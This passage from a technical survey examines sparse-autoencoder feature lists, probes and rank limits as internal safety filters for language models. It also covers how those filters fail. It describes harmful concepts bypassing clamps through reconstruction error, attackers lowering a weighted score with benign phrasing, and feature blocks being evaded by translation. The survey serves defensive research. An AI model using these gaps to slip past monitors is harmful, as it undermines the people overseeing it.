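Some features in larger dictionaries resembled several features in smaller ones, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the directions of 49,152 features. It broke each feature down into an average of about four pieces from a shared set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

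The pieces explained 55% of the variance in the features' directions. In another test, a language model read the descriptions of a feature's pieces and picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many features are therefore at least partly combinations, but the pieces leave much of the variance unexplained.

Sparsity also encourages features that combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine, one for each combination, uses only one. To block triangles, an operator would have to clamp one feature to zero in the smaller dictionary and three in the larger one. Clamping the "red triangle" feature would also remove information about red.

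Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and none of their dictionaries had millions of features. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to find the best one for each task. A safety team might therefore need different dictionaries for different rules.

### How omissions add up

Suppose a concept is spread over many features and an operator has put each one on the list with a probability of 0.9. If five of them are active on a token, the chance that at least one is missing from the list is

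1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

The table gives the result for other numbers of active features, assuming that the omissions are independent.

| Active features | At least one is missing | All are missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost never |

The middle column gives the relevant figures for clamping. With five active features, an allowlist would remove part of a legitimate concept 41% of the time, and a blocklist would leave part of a dangerous concept in place just as often. To reduce this to 5%, the operator would need about a 99% chance of listing each feature.

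The last column is the relevant one for a blocklist that only flags text, because one listed feature is enough to raise an alert. When a concept is spread over several features, flagging it can therefore be more reliable, but removing it completely can be harder.

Omissions probably aren't independent. A team that searches labels for "pathogen" may miss all five features because their labels name particular bacteria. Absorption also reduces the number of active features. On "short", for example, one feature was active instead of two. A monitor may therefore have fewer chances to detect the concept than the table suggests.

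### One feature with several uses

Someone developing a vaccine may ask how to grow a virus in cell cultures, and so may someone trying to make a weapon. Both questions could activate the same features for viruses, cells and laboratory work at similar strengths. Blocking these features would prevent the model from helping with the vaccine, and permitting them would allow it to help with the weapon. Changing the activation threshold for blocking can't separate the two requests if the strengths are the same.

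Other features, such as ones for military use or avoiding detection, may reveal the difference. But if two people send the same text after the same conversation, the model's activations are the same, so no rule based on those activations could identify which person wants the vaccine.

Feature splitting could help when requests are less ambiguous. A larger dictionary might have one feature for growing viruses in vaccine research and another for growing them as weapons, just as it has separate features for "the" in text about different subjects. But text about weapons production is rare, so the dictionary may have no feature for it.

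Aswal and Hudelot (2025) found many features with several uses when they built a blocklist for a small Llama model in *LLMSymGuard*. They trained an SAE with 8,192 features on 1,500 harmful prompts. They then discarded features that were rarely active or fired mainly on stock phrases, and all 134 that remained fired strongly on prompts from several categories of harm.

These features would work poorly in a list meant to block one kind of harm and permit another. The result may not apply to better dictionaries, though, because this SAE was trained on very little data (1,500 prompts) and was attached to the first layer's attention, where a model has done little processing.

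### Harmless features that are dangerous together

Suppose feature A represents aerosol sprays and feature B represents disease-causing bacteria. A question about asthma inhalers activates A, a question about food poisoning activates B, and a question about spraying bacteria over a crowd activates both. The operator wants to block only the last question.

| Blocklist | Inhaler question (A) | Food poisoning question (B) | Attack question (A and B) |
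|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| A only | Blocked | Permitted | Blocked |
| B only | Permitted | Blocked | Blocked |
| A and B | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A blocklist of single features blocks text when any listed feature fires, so it can't block two features only when they fire together. An allowlist has the same limit, because if it permits two features separately, it also permits them together.

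If the operator wrote rules for pairs of features instead, a full dictionary would have far too many pairs to review. Even 200 suspicious features form 19,900 pairs, which would take more than 330 hours to review at one minute each. The same 200 features form about 1.3 million groups of three.

Examples of two particular features firing together would also be hard to find. If each fires independently on one token in 1,000, both fire on about one token in a million, so finding 100 examples would take about 100 million tokens. Even a well-chosen pair can be ambiguous, since it might also fire on a legitimate question, such as a hospital engineer asking how ventilation spreads bacteria.

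A weighted sum needs far fewer numbers. It gives each feature a weight wᵢ and blocks the text if

Σ wᵢ fᵢ > τ

If features A and B each have a weight of 1 and usually fire at strength 1, a threshold of 1.5 blocks them only when they fire together. But if A fires alone at strength 2, it also crosses the threshold. The operator can prevent this by counting any strength above 1 as 1.

Weights can also be negative. In a medical assistant, the "overdose" feature might have a weight of 1 and the "emergency treatment" feature a weight of −1, so that the assistant can still help someone who has taken too many pills. An attacker could then ask for a lethal dose and add a sentence about emergency treatment to lower the score.

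The operator needs labelled examples of both dangerous and harmless text to learn good weights. The weights are also harder to audit than a list, because a weight of 0.3 on a feature doesn't mark it as permitted or blocked. The feature's effect depends on all the others.

### Counting features and smoothing directions

Aswal and Hudelot tested rules based on how many of their 134 features fired. They used 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, all rewritten as indirect questions. The threshold for firing was 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations above a feature's average strength, depending on the rule.

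| Rule for blocking a prompt | Harmful prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least 8 firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least 10 firings in the prompt | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| At least 8 different features fire on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama Guard, a separate safety model | 39.2% | 0% |

The rule that treats the features as an ordinary blocklist is almost useless, because it blocks harmful and harmless prompts at nearly the same rate. Requiring eight features to be active on the same token before blocking a prompt works much better. This rule catches twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard but blocks more than a fifth of harmless ones, which is too many for most products. Each result comes from the best of several settings, so performance on new text might be worse.

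Although the rule is simple, its decisions are hard to explain because it treats all of the about two trillion ways to choose eight features from 134 alike. Aswal and Hudelot's framework also lets an operator name the combinations to block. This would make the reason for each decision clearer, but someone would have to find those combinations.

Another approach is to change how the SAE learns. Yeon, Cinus and colleagues, in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025), assume that refusal and harmful compliance depend on patterns spread across many neurons. They build a graph that links neurons that tend to be active together, then encourage each feature's direction to have similar values on linked neurons. A standard penalty for this is

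Σ Aⱼₖ (dⱼ − dₖ)²

where dⱼ and dₖ are the direction's values on two neurons and Aⱼₖ is the strength of the link between them. With a link of strength 1, values of 3 and 0 give a penalty of 9, while values of 2 and 1 give a penalty of 1.

The method also averages the activations over a whole prompt, because the researchers consider safety a property of the prompt rather than of any single token. It then builds a bank of steering directions, with two gates that control when to use them.

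On Llama-3-8B, adding the graph to an otherwise identical system improved a measure of selective refusal, which means refusing harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The measure rose by 20.1 points on JailbreakBench and 16.8 on HarmBench, two tests of resistance to harmful requests. Yeon and colleagues also report that the method beat other steering methods and preserved performance on ordinary tasks.

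The comparison is good evidence that the graph improves steering, but weaker evidence that safety behaviour is spread out in the way the researchers assume, because smoothing might help for other reasons, such as reducing noise. The method also loses some of the appeal of a feature list, because an operator can test whether a bank of directions makes the model refuse the right requests but can't easily tell from it which concepts the model is permitted to use.

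### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, try to keep general and specific features in the same dictionary. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train the SAE to reconstruct each activation several times, using more of its features each time. The main part of the loss is

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

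where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features. A dictionary might have to work with its first 100 features, its first 1,000 and all 10,000. The first 100 therefore have to represent broad concepts, while later ones can be more specific.

In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" feature but not the "short" feature. If the "starts with S" feature doesn't fire on "short", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly either way, so reconstruction error doesn't push an ordinary SAE to keep the more general "starts with S" feature active.

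Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes on a model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one fired on female words and names, including "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", because that name had its own feature. In a toy model with known concepts, a Matryoshka SAE kept general features active when a more specific concept had its own feature, while a standard SAE did not.

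On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and were better at removing chosen concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that Matryoshka SAEs' results on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, improve or hold steady as the dictionary grows. This is encouraging for blocklists because a larger dictionary could cover more rare concepts without losing the general ones.

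The smaller nested dictionaries are prone to hedging, however. In the "short" example, the smallest dictionary can reduce its error further by mixing some of the meaning of "short" into its "starts with S" feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore give each nested dictionary its own weight in the loss, so that hedging and absorption partly cancel out. On Gemma-2-2B, making each weight 0.75 times that of the next larger dictionary gave better results than both a standard SAE and an ordinary Matryoshka SAE on three measures, including one for feature splitting. Higher weights did better on another measure of concept removal, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. They don't expect any single setting to work for every concept.

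### Listing groups of features

An operator can also keep an ordinary SAE and list groups of features instead of single ones. In a spelling experiment by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, one dictionary had separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". A classifier that used both had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one that used only the better of the two. Each additional feature improved the score by less than 0.01.

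Grouping therefore works well when a concept splits into a few large pieces. It handles absorption less well because each absorbing feature may cover only one word and hardly change the average score. For the letter N, no added feature improved the score by as much as 0.01. An operator who stops adding features once the gains are small would leave out a feature like "short", or one for the name of a particular nerve agent.

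## What passes through the reconstruction error?

An operator who leaves the "short" feature off a list can still find it later, because it is in the dictionary. But the operator can't put any part of the reconstruction error on either list, so they usually keep or drop all of it.

### Keeping or dropping the error

Most researchers who clamp features add the reconstruction error back afterwards, and Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, describe this as standard practice. Adding it back protects the model's abilities, because when no feature is clamped, the edited activation equals the original and the model behaves as it would without an SAE. Dropping the error changes the activation at every token, even if no blocked feature fires.

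But keeping the error lets computation bypass the list, and the error is often large. In Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries, it accounts for at most 35% of the variance. An error at that limit is typically about 59% as long as the activation's distance from its average (√0.35 ≈ 0.59).

Dropping the error closes this path at that layer and may also reduce harmful answers, as in the jailbreak experiments by Saiyed and colleagues, but it makes the model worse. Researchers usually report two measures of how much an SAE loses, and both can understate the loss.

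### Variance explained

The first measure compares the error with the normal spread of the activations:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always returns the average scores 0%.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show how a score close to 100% can hide a large error. Many language models produce enormous values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, often the first one. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance as a result. An SAE can rebuild that direction almost perfectly and still do badly on everything else. If the direction accounts for a share w of the variance, then

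unexplained overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained outside that direction

If an SAE fully reconstructs a part of the activations that holds 99% of the variance, it can miss a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99.67% overall. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant part unexplained.

They also checked dictionaries that other researchers had published. The table shows how many times larger the unexplained share becomes when the calculation leaves out the dominant direction.

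| Published dictionaries | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's for GPT-2 | 1.02 to 1.05 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope | 98.8 |

A small share of extreme activations inflates the last figure. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) trained a suite of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models after removing activations of extreme length. When Delisle and Tan removed roughly the same activations, about 0.8% at the layers they tested, the ratio fell to about 1.03. So the SAEs describe ordinary tokens about as well as their score implies, provided that the score was also computed on ordinary tokens.

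A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful features either. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would be useless for a list of features to permit or block. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a milder version of this problem in artificial data whose true features they knew. One type of SAE improved its reconstruction by exploiting the noise from overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

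### Loss recovered

The second measure looks at the model's predictions. Researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, measure the loss on the next token, and compare it with the loss when they set the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L is the unmodified model's loss, L_SAE the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero the loss with zeros.

Zeroing the residual stream destroys almost everything the model has computed, so L_zero is very high and even a poor SAE scores well by comparison. Suppose L is 2 and L_zero is 12. An SAE that raises the loss to 2.2 recovers 98%, and one that raises it to 3 still recovers 90%, although perplexity has risen from about 7 to 20.

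Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore proposed a different measure, the computing power needed to train a model with the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model. Substituting the SAE's reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss, but GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power.

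That estimate is for a 2024 SAE and a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. It makes the damage sound worse than the change in loss would, because large increases in training compute produce fairly small reductions in loss. But it is the more useful figure for an operator deciding whether to drop the error, since companies pay for those small reductions.

Researchers still use loss recovered with the zero baseline, for example in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The score can exceed 100%. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports 1.03 for its SAE with 64 active features per token, meaning the model predicted text better with the reconstruction than with its own activations. The improvement remained when the method chose a layer using only the model's own top prediction, without the correct next token. But an operator using the reconstruction would be running a model that computes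 something different from the original, so a low loss doesn't show that the reconstruction preserves everything in the activation.

### The cost in recent dictionaries

The increase in loss itself is easier to interpret, because a rise of 0.1 nats makes perplexity about 10% higher. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced the activations at four layers of Pythia-1.4B and, in its most favourable test, raised the loss from 2.260 to 2.398 nats, which makes perplexity about 15% higher. Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 result for Pythia-70M corresponds to a rise of 0.47 nats from replacing activations at a single layer. The models and SAEs differ too much for a fair comparison, but even the smaller increase would matter to a company selling access to a model.

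How much the loss rises also depends on where engineers attach the SAE. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than SAEs on the MLP or attention outputs, even though all left a similar share of variance unexplained. This makes sense because an MLP or attention output is only one addition to the stream, whereas an error in the stream itself affects everything later layers receive.

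Figures like these are usually averages over text similar to the SAE's training text, and the damage can be far greater on other tasks. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs in a model that answers questions about images. Accuracy fell slightly when SAE reconstructions replaced the activations on image tokens only, but it fell almost to chance when they replaced the activations on every token, and the model no longer gave coherent answers. This is probably because the SAEs had learned mostly from image captions with simple instructions, while the test used more complex multiple-choice questions. An operator therefore has to measure the damage on the tasks the model will actually do.

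### Linear and nonlinear error

If the error were random noise, keeping it would be harmless and dropping it would be a small improvement. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of it is predictable. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several open models and fitted a matrix B that predicts the error from the activation. This splits the error into two parts:

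linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

In the first section's example, the activation was (3, 4, 2, 1) and the error was (0, 0, 0, 1), because no feature covered the fourth axis. If the SAE always misses that axis, a matrix that keeps the fourth number and sets the rest to zero predicts the error exactly, so the error is entirely linear. If a feature instead fires only above a threshold of 0.5, the SAE leaves an error of 0.4 when the feature's concept has a strength of 0.4, and no error when the strength is 0.6. No matrix can reproduce that jump, so part of this error is nonlinear.

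Engels and colleagues report that the activation linearly predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length, though the predictable share in individual SAEs ranged from 15% to 72% for the error vector and from 70% to 95% for its squared length. The SAEs' reconstructions were about 10% too short, but this explains only a little of the error's predictability, because the linearly predictable part of the error mostly points in different directions from the activation.

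The linear error probably includes concepts for which the dictionary has no feature yet. In the middle layers, it shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same size for a given number of active features. At some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank a little too. A new SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained. One trained on the nonlinear error left 59%, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These modest differences support the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer missing features, but they don't establish it.

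Both parts of the error affect the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added only one of them back, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. An operator therefore can't drop the linear error, where missing concepts are most likely to be, and keep the rest without raising the loss.

Engels and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes token by token and found that the larger ones had large errors on mostly the same text as the smaller ones. A safety team can therefore run a small SAE to find out, with little compute, which kinds of text a larger one is likely to reconstruct poorly. A larger dictionary will reduce the errors, but the same subjects will probably remain the worst covered.

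### How the model responds to the error

The error's effect on the model also suggests that it isn't noise. In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original, and found that the reconstruction raised the loss more. Engels and colleagues note that this gap disappeared when later researchers moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction. A model probably uses only some directions in activation space, and a random step falls mostly outside them. An SAE's error lies largely along the directions the model uses, but is no more harmful than other steps along them.

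*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, from a project at AI Safety Camp, describes preliminary experiments on subject-verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B. After "The girls that the assistants hate", for example, the model has to continue with "go" and not "goes". Removing the residual stream's errors from the small set of features and errors that mattered most for the task destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb form. Restoring a small group of features in the middle and late layers repaired it completely. The earlier errors therefore seem to help compute those later features.

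In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, the researchers swapped in the error from a sentence that needed the other verb, and the model moved towards that verb. The error therefore contained some information about the particular sentence. One reader suggested that the model fails without the error only because the reconstruction is then unlike anything it normally receives, and this may be part of the explanation. The researchers suspect that the error holds intermediate steps spread across several layers, but they didn't finish testing this.

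If an operator keeps the error, a concept can therefore pass an early checkpoint without appearing as a feature, and later become a feature or affect the answer.

### A successful clamp may leave other routes open

Suppose a dangerous concept adds 4 along a feature's direction and 1.5 along a direction that no feature covers. A later layer produces the dangerous answer if the sum exceeds 3. Clamping the feature to zero leaves only 1.5, so the answer disappears and the safety team records a success. On another prompt, the concept adds 3.5 along the uncovered direction, so the model produces the dangerous answer even though the feature is still clamped to zero.

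In June 2026, Cui and colleagues found that behaviour suppressed by a clamp can return while the clamp still holds, mainly through the reconstruction error. Their experiments don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

The finding limits what a safety team can conclude from the tests described earlier. If clamping a feature changes the model's answer, the feature influences that answer, but the answer may not depend on that feature alone. Cui and colleagues call a feature that influences the answer a causal handle, and one that the answer depends on entirely a complete bottleneck. Nearly all the evidence for blocklists concerns causal handles. A low score on bioweapons questions shows that the clamp works on those questions, asked in that way. To claim that the clamp has blocked the knowledge, a team would also have to look for other routes to the same answers, and failing to find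 any wouldn't prove that none exist.

### Watching the error

An operator who keeps the error can at least monitor it. The simplest alarm responds to an unusually large error, one of the signals of unfamiliar activity discussed earlier. Engels and colleagues found that most of the variation in the error's size can be predicted from the activation, so a large error often reflects a kind of text that the SAE always reconstructs badly. The operator could therefore predict the error's squared length from the activation and raise an alarm only when the actual value is much higher. If the prediction accounts for 90% of the variance, the standard deviation of what remains is about a third of the original (√0.1 ≈ 0.32), so the alarm can respond to much smaller unexpected increases.

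The size of the error is still a crude signal. If the error normally has a length of 10 and a dangerous concept adds a perpendicular vector of length 2, the total length becomes √104, or about 10.2, and a 2% increase is too small for any practical threshold to detect.

A linear probe trained on the error can detect a small signal in a particular direction, whatever the error's total size. It can find a concept that has no feature, and the strong, familiar features interfere little because the SAE has already removed most of their contribution. The team needs labelled examples of the concept, so a probe extends a blocklist but doesn't help an allowlist guard against dangers that nobody has named. The team could also use the probe's direction to edit the error before adding it back, but this would block only one direction in a residual stream that, in Gemma-2-9B, has 3,584 dimensions.

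A second dictionary could be trained on the error of the first without labels, but its features would still not capture much of that error. When Engels and colleagues trained SAEs on the two parts of the error, each SAE left more than half of the variance unexplained.

### Making the error cheaper to drop

The other approach is to improve the SAE until the operator can drop the error without much harm. Adding features helps only up to a point. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 results includes a minimum error that remains however large the dictionary is. This minimum is about 20% of the variance with 32 active features per token, and about 18% with 128. These values are extrapolated far beyond the dictionaries they trained, but they are consistent with the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found at every size. A better encoder doesn't remove this nonlinear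 error either. When Engels and colleagues used a slower, more thorough method to choose each token's feature strengths, the unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed.

Developers can also train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. McDougall and colleagues did this for a few of their SAEs in a short second round of training, with the loss

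loss = (MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

MSE is the usual squared reconstruction error. KL measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. The factor α rescales KL to the size of MSE, and β sets its weight, so the two terms count equally when β is 1.

Training an SAE with a KL loss on the model's output should make dropping the reconstruction error less damaging, because the SAE uses its limited capacity for whatever affects that output. It doesn't fix the SAE's failure to capture rare concepts, though, because KL is also averaged over ordinary text.

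Delisle and Tan suggest removing the dominant direction from the activation before the activation enters the SAE and adding it back afterwards, so that the SAE can use its features for everything else. With the same number of active features, their SAEs damaged the models up to 44% less than ordinary ones and reduced the remaining error by up to 34%. The gain was large only in models where one direction dominates. An operator who used this method and dropped the rest of the error would leave one number per token unchecked, which is a much narrower path than the full error and fairly easy to monitor.

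### Lists at several layers

A concept that sits in the error at one layer may have a feature at another, so an operator could check several layers. If the operator keeps the error, each extra checkpoint may catch what earlier ones missed. It is uncertain how much this helps. Engels and colleagues tried to predict an SAE's error from the output of other SAEs just before it in the model and could explain at most about 10% of it, so features at neighbouring points account for little of what is missing. Checkpoints further apart may do better, as the verb experiment suggests, but a late checkpoint leaves the operator fewer layers in which to act.

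Dropping the error at several layers degrades the model's predictions more than dropping it at one, because each SAE after the first receives an activation that the earlier ones have already changed. The loss of 2.398 in *ReSAE* came from a test that avoided this problem by giving each SAE a clean activation, which a working filter can't do. The new SAEs in the study explained less of the variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better in this test, so an operator who chose by variance explained would have picked the ordinary ones.

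The most thorough design would put an allowlist on every MLP and attention output and drop the reconstruction error each time. Everything in the residual stream except the token's embedding would then have passed through an allowlist. Dropping errors at these points also does less harm than dropping them in the residual stream. But a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma-2-2B, would need 52 dictionaries, each with its own allowlist. If each one raised the loss by only 0.02 nats and the increases added up, the total increase would be about 1 nat, which would almost triple the model's perplexity.

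## Do probes, dense directions or separate modules do the job better?

All these repairs take work, and the most thorough design would need dozens of dictionaries. An operator could set permissions on something other than SAE features, such as a linear probe's score, a direction calculated from labelled examples, or a part of the model that developers built for the purpose.

### Detecting harmful intent

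In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAE features with linear probes. A linear probe scores each activation x as w · x + b, and training on labelled examples sets the vector w and the constant b. The team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a practical task. They chose detecting that a user wants something harmful, and counted a prompt as harmful even if a jailbreak had made the model comply.

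The researchers expected features to have an advantage on prompts unlike the training data. A probe can learn any accidental pattern in the full activation, and a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less prone to this. To test this, they built a second set of prompts that differed from the first in several ways.

| | Training prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | HarmBench (harmful) and Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | AdvBench (harmful), prompts that only seem toxic, and internal chat data |
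| Jailbreaks | Four, including role play and a GCG attack | Two others |
| Harmless tasks applied to the original text | Count the words, or ignore one item in a list | Repeat in capitals, or list synonyms |

The last row is a hard test for a list of features because features for explosives may fire when someone asks for a word count of a bomb recipe, even though that person isn't asking for help with a bomb.

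At layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.999 on new ones. No single SAE feature fully separated even the training prompts. Classifiers that combined up to about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the score by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on new ones. At that score, the probe ranks roughly one harmful prompt in 20 below a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with one in 1,000 for the original activations. The reconstruction therefore left out information about harmful intent, and the loss mattered most on unfamiliar prompts, which are the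 kind an attacker would write.

The researchers aren't sure why the features did worse. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary might not represent it with a few features. Or the dictionary may lack the relevant concepts or represent them badly, which better SAEs could fix.

The comparison understates the features' usefulness in one respect. In an early version of the test, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a feature that fired on question marks was among the best at separating them from the harmful prompts. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final test, so the linear probe also benefited from what they had learned from the SAE.

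After these results and negative findings elsewhere, the team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority, but it still recommended SAEs for exploring unexplained model behaviour. Google continued working on SAEs and later released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries.

### A comparison on 113 tasks

Detecting harmful intent might just be a bad task for SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared it with five standard methods that used the full activations.

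To make the comparison realistic, they simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They tested whether adding SAE classifiers to the choices improved results on separate test data. With plenty of training examples, the practitioner chose an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result became slightly worse. Adding SAE classifiers didn't improve the average when examples were scarce or one class was much rarer than the other. In a direct comparison, SAE classifiers also did no better than a standard probe when up to half of the training labels were wrong.

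The researchers also tested eight tasks on prompts that differed from the training data, and the standard probe again did better overall. In one task, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it never fired on the French phrase. A user could get past a block based on such a feature by writing in another language.

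Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage on a biology task for SAE classifiers that used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the SAE beat the standard methods on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. But the standard methods still used only the last token. When the comparison included a probe that could also combine information from the whole prompt, the SAE's share fell to 8.7%.

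### Directions calculated from examples

A dense direction plays the same role as an SAE feature's direction, but researchers calculate it from labelled examples. The simplest method, difference-in-means, uses the same kind of average difference as the dense steering tested against CC-Delta. An operator can also detect the concept by measuring how far an activation lies along the dense direction.

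*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with SAEs, prompting, fine-tuning and several others. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma 2 chat models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published labels of SAE features, so if a label was right, the dictionary had a feature for that concept. The comparison therefore left out the problem of concepts missing from the dictionary.

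The methods that needed training data had at most 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. A language model wrote the examples for less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent per concept. The detection test also included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was their harmonic mean, so one low rating reduced it more than it would reduce a simple average. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any rating gives zero overall.

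Wu and colleagues found that SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning, and difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection.

SAEs have done better at suppressing concepts, which a blocklist requires. CC-Delta clearly beat dense steering on two of four models, and Dynamic SAE Guardrails removed far more dangerous knowledge than gradient-based unlearning.

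### A reply in favour of SAEs

In May 2026, *Steering LLMs?* argued that AxBench had underestimated SAEs, partly because many of the features had poor labels. The paper replaces labels written by a language model with tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Its procedure has four steps:

1. For each post, measure the share of tokens on which each feature fires.
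2. Treat the feature as a classifier that predicts a tag, such as "baseball", whenever that share exceeds a threshold.
3. Score how well its predictions match the real tags, ignoring tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a very low output score.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

The paper then steered Gemma-2-9B with these features, using a suitable strength for each. With tags from several of the websites, the features scored about as well as LoRA fine-tuning had in AxBench, although prompting was still better. The features nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the gap came from less fluent or less relevant responses. The paper calls this kind of steering "controlled damage" and describes it as less useful in production.

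Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so features chosen for what activates them usually had the matching effect on the output. This is more encouraging for blocklists than Arad and colleagues' finding that few features scored high for both activation and effect.

The procedure is harder to use for safety, however. It needs labelled text, which removes one of the main attractions of an SAE. It also keeps only the concepts with the best features, whereas a safety team has to start with a particular danger and may find that no feature matches it well.

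### Keeping a model on one subject

The STEM experiment by Delcourt and colleagues is the closest evidence for a company that wants its assistant to refuse everything outside one subject. They added refusal as a fifth option to each four-option MMLU question. A probe worked best. Prompting failed to keep the model on STEM, even when the model had to say whether a question was about STEM before answering it.

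The probes used attention and MLP outputs from every fifth block of the model. The researchers kept the probe with the highest validation accuracy, and the software refused any question that probe classified as outside STEM. Accuracy on out-of-scope questions fell to 5% or less, and to below 1% in the humanities and social sciences.

The probe also rejected some legitimate questions. Accuracy on STEM questions fell by 6.5% in the 3-billion-parameter model, which might be acceptable, and by 18% in the 1-billion-parameter model, which probably is not. Fine-tuning the smaller model reduced STEM accuracy by less than 1%, but it reduced accuracy on the other subjects by only slightly more than 5%. Yunis and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024, with probes that rejected out-of-scope requests well but also rejected too many legitimate ones.

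### Limiting what the weights can compute

Probes and features describe a model that developers trained for other purposes. Rauba and colleagues instead change the model so that an operator can reduce what it can compute. They define privilege as the internal computation a model can reach while handling a request. One component monitors the request, a second chooses a privilege level, and a third enforces that level inside the model.

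The enforcement works by limiting the rank of the weight matrices, which is the number of independent directions in which a matrix can write its output. The researchers replace each chosen matrix with a sum of simple pieces:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each aᵢ is a row of numbers that is multiplied by the input, and each bᵢ is a column that gives a direction for the output. The privilege level g sets how many pieces the model may use. If a matrix has three pieces and g is 2, the model can't use the third, whatever the prompt. Raising g to 3 restores it. The researchers fine-tune the model at full rank and at randomly chosen lower ranks, because cutting an ordinary model's matrices without this training damages the model badly.

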